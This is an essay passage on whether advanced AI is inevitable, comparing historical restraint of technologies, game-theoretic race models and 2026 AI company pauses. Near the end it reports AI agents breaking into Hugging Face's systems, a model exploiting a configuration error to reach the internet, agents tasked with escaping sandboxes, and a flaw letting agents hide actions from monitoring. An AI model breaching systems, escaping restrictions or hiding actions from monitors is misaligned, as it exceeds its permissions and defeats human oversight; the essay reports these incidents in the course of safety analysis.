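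Fisher and Severini argue more convincingly against certainty. To be sure that AI will transform society, a person must be sure of all three necessary assumptions. If someone gave each assumption an 80 per cent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all three were true would be only about 51 per cent. Surveys of experts may not provide separate support. In 2014, Bostrom estimated when human-level AI might arrive using surveys in which about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences run by the surveyors. Many of those respondents probably already shared the assumptions that the surveys seemed to confirm.

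Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. Fisher and Severini argue that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors already think it is and race to build it first. Company leaders can encourage this belief by how they tell the history. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which one sentence goes from thousands of years of discovery, to melting sand for computer chips, to AI that builds better AI. Altman names no actor except "we", leaving out the rival research programmes and the investors who chose between them, so the result looks like the natural end of a process that nobody directed.

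*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly argues that scenarios of gradual AI development understate how much institutions and interests shape technology. It accepts that physical and energy limits will constrain what AI can do. Those limits rule out some futures but do not determine which of the others will happen.

### Which inevitability claim survives?

The claim that technology must arrive in one particular form has the least support. Inventions depend on earlier ones but could still have arrived in many different orders, isolated societies solved similar problems in different ways, and capitalist and communist governments have used the same machines. This history is not enough to support Barnett and colleagues' claim that AI must replace workers altogether. They may be right that replacement will eventually be cheaper, and Drago himself concedes that AI designed to assist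 people might not stay competitive at every task. But laws could keep a cheaper method from taking over every job by reserving some decisions for people. Whether such laws would survive international competition depends on politics.

A technology's being possible does not mean it will arrive soon. How soon it arrives depends on how many people are working on it and how much money they have. Advanced AI may well arrive soon, because companies are spending heavily on it and its value is obvious. If those companies lost their funding or governments restricted their work, that estimate would have to change.

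If a capability is physically possible and people can see that it would be valuable, someone will probably discover how to achieve it eventually, as long as research continues broadly and nobody maintains an effective ban. According to the completion conjecture, even a ban on that one capability would fail in the end, but the history of invention cannot establish so strong a claim. People may also choose not to build something they know how to build, as has happened so far with human cloning.

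## What does the record of restrained technologies show?

Human cloning is easy to refuse because hardly anyone would gain much from it soon. Barnett and colleagues think restraint fails when a technology offers an advantage that is quick, overwhelming and impossible to get any other way. Testing this claim requires cases that meet all three conditions and cases that don't.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The collection leaves out projects that people dropped because they did not work. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has surveyed technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built for any reason, including failure. He summarised the survey in Verfassungsblog's *Paths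 Untaken* (2022). Maas has counted about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more study.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons come closest to meeting all three conditions. They let a state threaten destruction that no conventional force could match, and an industrial country can build them within years. In 1963 only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had them. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes President John F. Kennedy's fear that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In a later answer, Kennedy mentioned as many as 25. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) now lists nine: the original four plus China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

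Kennedy predicted ten nuclear powers "unless we are successful", after a reporter asked about the long failure to agree on a nuclear test ban (*The President's News Conference*, Kennedy, 1963). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban in August 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The low number of nuclear powers today therefore does not show that he misjudged how many countries wanted the bomb.

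According to Maas, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If today's nine nuclear states are all in that count, between 71 and 76 per cent of the programmes left no arsenal. South Africa is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons that it built itself. It secretly built six bombs, and in 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that it had dismantled them all. But the bombs had already lost much of their use. When de Klerk took office in 1989, the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and South Africa badly wanted to escape its isolation. White rule was also ending, and his government may not have wanted to leave the weapons to its successor.

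For many other countries, a US promise to defend them was a substitute for having their own bomb. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop working on nuclear weapons. Whether a technology can be replaced therefore depends partly on politics, and this substitute is only as reliable as the promise. A SIPRI researcher told the German broadcaster DW that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO. SIPRI sees a general trend of governments relying on nuclear weapons again.

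Most states have gone without nuclear weapons, but humanity has not. The best chance to avoid them probably came in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from this failure. One is that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Another is that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, even if most fail.

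*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. There were about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But the number in military stockpiles for potential use rose by roughly 130 over the previous year, to about 9,745. The reductions since the Cold War show that governments can cut back a weapon of great military value, though they cut furthest when they had many more warheads than they needed.

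### Biological weapons and Japanese guns

Biological weapons do not clearly meet the determinists' conditions, because their military value is doubtful. A disease takes days to make people ill, its spread depends on the weather, and it may infect the attacker's own side. When President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, he still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or keeping these weapons but provides no inspectors.

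The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its bioweapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as its best example of a government secretly doing something widely considered unethical.

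A determined state could therefore break the ban for almost two decades. The violation also fits poorly with the determinists' test, because the Soviet Union spent heavily on a weapon whose advantage was uncertain and replaceable. Governments may pursue a technology because they overestimate it or suspect that an enemy is pursuing it.

Maas also lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868. The best-known account comes from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in very large numbers. Perrin argued that the country later returned to the sword, partly because the government restricted gunmaking and partly because the samurai, the warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman.

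Later historians have challenged this account. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) shows that guns remained common in villages, where farmers used them to drive off boar and deer. The shogun's armies also used guns against the Shimabara rebels in 1637 and 1638. The government controlled who could make and own guns but did not ban them.

Japan largely stopped improving its guns. It could do this safely because the Tokugawa had defeated their rivals at home and kept most foreigners out, so better guns would have brought little advantage. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers quickly began to buy and build modern weapons. The case is therefore good evidence that military technology can stand still for two centuries without competition, but it gives little support to the idea that a country can refuse an advantage its rivals are using.

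### Cloning and gene editing

In 1996, scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned human cloning. The United States has no federal law against it, yet nobody has produced a confirmed human clone there or anywhere else. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) stresses that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, even though they have not explicitly coordinated and she thinks such technologies would make a country more competitive.

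If so, the gain from cloning would be slow, as Barnett and colleagues argue, and a government would need thousands of cloned children to affect its economy. Couples who cannot conceive can use donated eggs or sperm instead. Cloning fails all three of the determinists' conditions, so people's refusal of it is weak evidence that they could refuse something more useful.

Editing an embryo's genes has more to offer, because it might spare a family a serious inherited disease for generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable *CCR5*, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists around the world condemned him, since doctors already had safe ways to protect the children of HIV-positive fathers from infection. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made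 implanting an edited embryo a crime.

The reaction did not end interest in the technology. By 2025 at least three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards heritable editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said that it would first study whether the procedure could be made safe. In the same year, three scientific and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Since 2015 Congress has prevented the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos, but that restriction is part of a spending law and must be renewed regularly. Many families can already test several embryos and choose one without the disease, so most of them do not need editing. Editing could become much more tempting if scientists learned to improve traits such as intelligence that depend on many genes.

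### Reactors, airliners and vaccine trials

The largest measured sacrifices come from civilian technologies. AI Impacts' nuclear power case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares countries that made very different choices. France produced about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy closed all four of its nuclear plants by 1990 after a referendum. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany decided the same year to close its reactors.

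The United States never rejected nuclear power outright, but its regulator added safety rules, sometimes while a plant was already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. To estimate what the country lost, AI Impacts calculated the effect of moving 20 per cent of its electricity from coal to nuclear power. Under better regulation, nuclear electricity might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, which would save $16 billion a year on 800 million megawatt-hours. Cleaner air would also prevent some 20,000 early deaths a year.

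These figures depend heavily on which fuel nuclear power replaces. If it replaced natural gas instead of coal, it would save almost nothing in direct costs and prevent about 2,000 deaths. The estimate for Germany is less hypothetical. Closing half of its reactors raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused about 1,100 additional early deaths from air pollution. The harm avoided from nuclear waste and possible accidents was worth only about $0.2 billion.

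Rich democracies have therefore refused benefits worth billions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that economic pressure always leads to adoption. But nuclear power was replaceable, so it does not meet the determinists' conditions. Some of the refusals are also weakening. In 2025 Belgium repealed its law to phase out nuclear power, Italy's government approved a bill that would allow new reactors, and President Donald Trump set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor in 2025.

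Even if a technology has no substitute now, people may be able to develop one. Drago gives the example of renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power long before they could compete with fossil fuels, and the subsidies helped make them cheap. A society that wants to give up a dangerous technology could therefore start by paying for a safer way to get the same benefits.

Supersonic airliners offered a much smaller advantage. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time, but it burned a lot of fuel and few people could afford a ticket. The United States stopped funding its own supersonic airliner in 1971 and banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Concorde flew until 2003. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound, and that June Trump ordered regulators to repeal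 the ban over land. Economics probably did as much as law to end supersonic travel, so its end is a weak example of restraint.

Medicine provides a stronger example. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works, which can be much quicker than waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value at stake at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Yet the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics committees had reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving a trial that goes wrong but rarely for refusing one that would have saved lives.

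Geoengineering could be worth even more. A country might reduce global warming by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could produce benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Scientists avoided the subject until the editor of a climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, after which the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Activists have blocked even small experiments, objecting that nobody has shown the method to be safe, though finding out whether it is safe requires experiments.

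### Mirror life

Some scientists want to stop the creation of mirror bacteria before anyone knows how to make them. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would contain the mirror images of these and other molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because those systems recognise molecules partly by their shape. Viruses that attack bacteria might not infect it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through the environment and kill on a huge scale.

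The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try to create them unless new evidence showed that they were safe. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had worked towards creating such bacteria. Participants at a conference in California in February 2025 supported a similar restriction, and researchers discussed it further in Paris that June. They disagreed mainly about where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins, could help chemists develop drugs that last longer in the body, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

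Geneticists showed similar restraint in 1974, when they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and then resumed most of the work under safety rules. Mirror life may be easier to give up, because chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without a living cell. However, the agreement on mirror life won't really be tested until a laboratory could build a mirror cell.

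### Comparing the cases

| Case | Benefit forgone | Could rivals defect? | Ease of detection | Duration | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large military power | Yes, and nine states have them | Fairly easy | Since the 1960s for most states | Most states still abstain |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful military value | Yes, and the Soviet Union did | Hard | Since 1972 | Treaty in force after a major secret violation |
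| Tokugawa guns | Small without rivals | Few at home, but foreigners could | Fairly easy | About 250 years | Controls ended under foreign threat |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Yes | Hard | About 30 years | No confirmed clone |
| Heritable gene editing | Moderate, perhaps large later | Yes, and He Jiankui did | Hard | Since the 2010s | Bans remain, but companies are preparing |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Yes, openly | Very easy | Decades in some countries | Partly reversed |
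| Supersonic airliners | A few hours per flight | Yes, openly | Very easy | Since 1973 over US land | Reversal under way |
| Challenge trials | Faster vaccines | Yes | Easy | Since 1974 | Rare but permitted |
| Geoengineering | Perhaps trillions of dollars a year | Yes | Easy at full scale | Since 1974 | More research, no full-scale use |
| Mirror life | Uncertain | Not yet | Hard | Since 2024 | Nobody can make it yet |

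People have refused some very large benefits, but the people who decided rarely expected to gain much themselves. Cleaner air from nuclear power would help millions of people slightly, and no company can charge them for it. A drug company might not have earned much more by selling its covid vaccine two months earlier. AI Impacts considers the decision-makers' small stake the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Nuclear weapons are different because the government that builds them gains the power.

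In almost every case, rivals could still use the technology, but this usually did little harm to those who abstained. French reactors don't threaten Italy, and a clone born in one country would not weaken another. But a state without nuclear weapons may have a lot to fear from a neighbour that has them, so nuclear restraint has needed alliances, inspections and threats. In Tokugawa Japan, the government had removed most of the competition by force.

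Ease of detection matters most when someone has a reason to cheat. Cloning is hard to detect, yet the bans have held for three decades, because a scientist who cloned a baby would mostly want fame and would have to confess to get it. He Jiankui revealed his own experiment. The Soviet government wanted weapons rather than fame, so it could keep its work secret. AI Impacts argues that social norms can restrain even powerful companies. It imagines Pfizer infecting volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, and thinks the company might not have survived the loss of its reputation. Such norms do much less to restrain a secret military laboratory.

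In several cases, limiting the use of a technology also slowed its development. Builders normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. When countries built fewer nuclear reactors, builders learned less, and the next reactors stayed expensive. Restraint can therefore reinforce itself in the short run, contrary to what the completion conjecture might suggest. But this effect is weaker if rivals keep building or if progress in other fields solves the same problems.

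When restraint weakened, the benefits had usually grown or the technology had become easier to use. Japan urgently needed modern guns when foreign warships arrived. New gene-editing tools made it possible to alter embryos, and the need for secure, low-carbon electricity strengthened the case for nuclear reactors. Restraint has held best where the temptation has stayed small, as with cloning.

No technology in the table clearly met all three of the determinists' conditions and was still refused by everyone, so the record does not refute their claim. But there is very little evidence for it, because only nuclear weapons clearly come close to meeting the conditions, and the atomic bomb was developed during a world war by a country that feared Germany might build one first. One failure of restraint under such unusual pressure cannot establish that restraint always fails.

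### Missing cases and short histories

The record of restraint is incomplete because technologies that were never built leave less evidence than arms races do, sometimes only a memo. Maas argues that people therefore underestimate how often governments have held back. For example, Edward Teller, a physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton weapon, 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Few people have heard of it because it never got past the design stage. Historians may also assume too quickly that a government dropped a project because it was unworkable, when the reason was a treaty, public pressure or a quarrel between ministries.

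But some apparent examples of restraint are only delays. Maas's survey includes the flying shuttle, a simple improvement to the loom that nobody introduced until 1733, some five thousand years after weaving began, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Similarly, in Grace's example of penicillin, Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases don't show that people can decide to keep a valuable technology away.

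Motives are also hard to establish. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. But the batteries of the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which would have put off anyone who wanted to drive a long way. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive, so engineers may have abandoned them for practical reasons. We therefore cannot treat all 160 candidates as successful refusals. Nobody knows how many tempting technologies people pursued without hesitation, so the count also can't show how often people refuse them.

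Even a real success may not last. Human cloning has been a realistic possibility for about 30 years. If the chance of someone breaking the restraint were a constant 2 per cent a year, the restraint would have a 55 per cent chance of surviving 30 years but only a 0.2 per cent chance of surviving 300. If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, those figures would be 97 per cent and 74 per cent. Three decades without a clone are plausible at either rate, so that record doesn't establish whether the restraint is likely to last for centuries.

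A rough rule gives some idea of how little the past can tell us. If a restraint has lasted *T* years and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will last at least another *t* years is

P = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

The rule assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the restraint's total lifetime. It gives cloning an even chance of remaining off limits for another 30 years and a 9 per cent chance of remaining so for another 300. People usually know more about a technology than how long it has been restrained. Restraint should be less likely to last than the rule suggests if the technology keeps getting cheaper, and much more likely to last if a better substitute has made the technology pointless.

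Two of Maas's examples of restraint now look weaker. The United States abandoned nuclear-powered cruise missiles in 1964, but in October 2025 Russia claimed to have flown one for 14,000 kilometres. The United States also dropped its plans to put missile interceptors in orbit in the 1990s, then revived them in 2025 as part of the "Golden Dome" programme. Someone studying either technology twenty years earlier could reasonably have counted it as a success for restraint.

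### How AI differs

Advanced AI is much closer to nuclear weapons than to cloning in what it offers. Companies already sell it and can keep a large share of the value they create. Maas notes that governments found it easier to abandon technologies that took many years of work and produced nothing profitable along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the project or the public already disliked it. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI, so he does not think the historical record offers a reliable plan for stopping it.

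Some forms of AI may still not meet the test. A hospital looking for new drugs might be able to use a specialised system instead of superintelligence, just as a country can use solar panels instead of reactors. The more narrower AI can do, the less people give up by refusing the most dangerous kind. Barnett and colleagues would reply that systems able to do every job will eventually outcompete narrower ones.

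Grace questions whether dangerous AI offers an advantage. People have no selfish reason to build a superintelligent system that would probably kill them, however valuable a safe one would be. Her argument works only if the builders believe in the danger. Once a nuclear bomb had exploded, everyone could see what it did, but AI developers disagree about the risk, and an optimistic company may go ahead when its rivals would stop.

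AI also spreads more easily than most of the technologies in the table. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and tried to control its export, but Barnett and colleagues recount that this effort collapsed within about five years because the software spread over the internet. Anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it in the same way. Training the most advanced models, however, takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than copies of software. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if powerful systems continue to need large facilities and equipment that governments can track. But an inspector can recognise a reactor from its design, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

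Partial success would also be worth less with superintelligence than with nuclear technology. If one country in ten builds nuclear power plants, the world has roughly a tenth of the accidents it would have if they all did. A single superintelligent system, however, might endanger everyone. The world has survived nine nuclear-armed states and is better off with nine than with 25, but if nine states built superintelligence, restraint would have failed.

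In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett warns that governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they later want to. Chips could spread too widely, better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed, or a company could release a catastrophically dangerous model that nobody could recall. He thinks it may be impossible to recognise the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to take fairly cheap steps now that would let them stop later. Governments could wait for an accident before banning most technologies in the table, but an AI accident might come after the technology has spread beyond their control.

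## Does rivalry between states and companies make advanced AI unavoidable?

A government that wants to hold back a dangerous technology has to consider what its rivals will do. The political scientist Allan Dafoe bases a version of technological determinism on this kind of competition between groups of people, through a mechanism he calls *military-economic adaptationism*. Barnett and colleagues instead argue largely from the way inventions depend on one another.

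Suppose one country adopts a technology that makes it richer or better armed. Its neighbours can adopt it too, or they can refuse and risk defeat or dependence. Governments that foresee this will adopt the technology before anyone forces them to. After many rounds of this, the surviving countries all use the technologies that give a competitive advantage, even if most, or even all, of their people would have preferred a world without them. Tokugawa Japan escaped this pressure only while it had no serious rivals.

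Dafoe thinks that scholars disagree about determinism partly because they study history at different scales. A historian who follows one factory for ten years sees managers and workers making real choices. One who compares continents over several centuries sees that states without modern armies mostly lost their independence or copied the states that had them. Both can be right, because competition limits the long-run result much more than any single decision.

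The mechanism works best with many competitors and plenty of time. AI has two leading states and a handful of leading companies, so a few people's decisions could change the result. Competition also rewards only technologies that strengthen the groups that adopt them. Grace's argument implies that a superintelligence would not strengthen its builders if they could not control it. Leaders who doubted the danger might still build one.

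### When does holding back pay?

Game theory makes the choice more exact. Imagine two rivals who must each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards advanced AI or hold back. One of them values the possible results as follows:

- *a* if both hold back
- *b* if only it races
- *c* if only the rival races
- *d* if both race

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and racing is worth *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Holding back pays when

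*p*(*a* − *b*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*)

If *b* is greater than *a* and *d* is greater than *c*, this can never be true, however likely the rival is to hold back. Both sides race and end up with *d*, even if both prefer *a*. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who call the AI race unstoppable usually have something like it in mind.

If *a* is now 3, *b* 2, *c* 0 and *d* 1, the condition becomes *p* > 1 − *p*, so holding back is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may run off after a hare. Racing alone is now worse than joint restraint, so the only reason to race is fear that the other side will. Each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so shared expectations can produce either restraint or a race.

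The game the rivals are playing depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose joint restraint is worth 6 to a country. If there is no disaster, racing alone is worth 10, racing together 5 and falling behind 2. A disaster would leave everyone with nothing. If any race has a chance *r* of ending in disaster, the expected payoffs are *b* = 10(1 − *r*) for racing alone, *d* = 5(1 − *r*) for racing together and *c* = 2(1 − *r*) for falling behind.

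| Chance of disaster (*r*) | Value of racing alone | Holding back pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | never pays |
| 50% | 5 | 60% |
| 90% | 1 | 6% |

A government that expects disaster would hold back even if there were only a fairly small chance that its rival would too, but one that thinks AI is fairly safe would race regardless. If the two governments disagree this much and both know it, the worried one has almost no reason to expect its rival to hold back, and on these numbers it would do slightly better by racing too. That result depends on disaster being equally likely whether one country races or both do, and a race between two might well be more dangerous.

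Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain restraint if they meet repeatedly. Each can hold back for as long as the other does, and race forever once the other races. Holding back is then in each rival's interest if the chance of another round is at least (*b* − *a*)/(*b* − *d*), where *a* is the payoff when both hold back, *b* the payoff from racing alone and *d* the payoff when both race. With payoffs of 3, 4 and 1, that chance is one third. AI development offers many rounds if it consists of small steps that rivals can observe. A country that expects a single breakthrough to decide the contest has no reason to hold back for the sake of later rounds.

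### How careful would the racers be?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes a race and studies how many precautions the competitors would take. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

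A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe success no better than a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's ability and the best team leads the next by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. It gains by doing so only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

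*s* = Δ/*e*

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. A bigger lead allows more caution, and more enmity allows less.

If nobody knows even their own team's ability, the *n* teams all choose the same level instead:

*s* = μ/(*ne*)

again up to a maximum of 1. Here abilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1.

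| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely, as one would expect. Surprisingly, it finds that more information about the teams' capabilities does too. Teams without this information choose their safety precautions for an average race, while those that can see they are almost level cut their precautions drastically.

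The result applies to knowledge of what rivals can do. Knowing whether they are keeping a promise can instead raise *p* and favour restraint in a stag hunt. An agreement to inspect each other's laboratories might provide both kinds of knowledge. The model leaves out such agreements, as well as any government that could punish a careless team, so it shows why a race would be dangerous but not that one is unavoidable.

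### A race that people talk themselves into

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the AI race between the United States and China is partly self-fulfilling. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) disputes the popular claim that both countries are racing to build superintelligence and that the winner will dominate the world. Chinese policy has put more weight on using AI throughout the economy than on building superintelligence. American companies and officials, meanwhile, have cited the race as a reason for lighter regulation and more government support. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is seeking permanent dominance, they will have a good reason to start racing for superintelligence themselves.

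He and the philosopher Stephen Cave had warned in 2018 that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing, because it encourages haste and makes cooperation look naive. The atomic bomb is a partial precedent, because the German project the Americans feared turned out to be far behind.

Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* treats *AI 2027*, an influential scenario about this rivalry from Lifland's AI Futures Project, as speculative science fiction. In the scenario, American leaders feel they must keep building more capable systems or lose catastrophically to China. It has two endings: in one, safety rules lead to a benign AI, and in the other, called "Race", AI takes over. Its writers intended it as a warning, but a reader could still come away more convinced that China is racing.

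Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where expecting less restraint from each other can lead both to race and so seem to confirm the expectation. In a prisoner's dilemma they would race whatever they believed about each other, so a better story would not help. The story can also change how bad coming second looks. If *c* falls from 0 to −8 in the earlier example, because people now think the loser will be at the winner's mercy, holding back is the better choice only when *p* is above 90 per cent.

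However, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek has said that he wants to build AI with general human abilities, and in 2025 the head of Alibaba set superintelligence as a goal. Chinese developers have also put great effort into learning from American models, including through *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, about 13 million of them by the Chinese company MiniMax. In September, it disclosed a campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges.

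This is good evidence that Chinese companies want to keep up with the frontier, especially in coding, but weaker evidence about whether the Chinese government wants superintelligence. Dafoe's mechanism doesn't require either government to want it, though. If better AI helps a country with cyberattacks, weapons and exports, ordinary competition could still bring both countries much closer to superintelligence.

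### The companies slow down, a little

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of the leading American AI companies, warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Without calling for a slowdown, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make one possible, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

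Schulman said he had signed to help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This matters in a stag hunt because each company may privately prefer joint restraint but will not act on that preference unless it thinks the others share it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. This was a remarkable change in what these companies, which seldom agreed, were willing to say.

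They had also begun to delay their own work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models.

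During that pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

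Anthropic went further in November by delaying a training run, though no accident had forced it to. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give Anthropic time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lotz (2026) also reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

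The announcement was not entirely new. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that in a filing of 26 October, before its shares began trading, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. It also complains that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Meanwhile Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

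These criticisms matter because rivals who cannot confirm a pause have little reason to raise their estimate of *p*, which limits what the delay can achieve. But the newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The pause also went further than the company's June pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same.

Some earlier restraint had required a larger sacrifice. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June because hackers might misuse it, and Amodei later estimated that this had used up much of the company's lead of several months. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company would not make such a sacrifice. Armstrong and colleagues' model fits better, since a leader in it can give up some of its lead for safety. The model may also explain why the pauses were short, since a company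 only a few months ahead has little lead to give up.

### Rules for everyone

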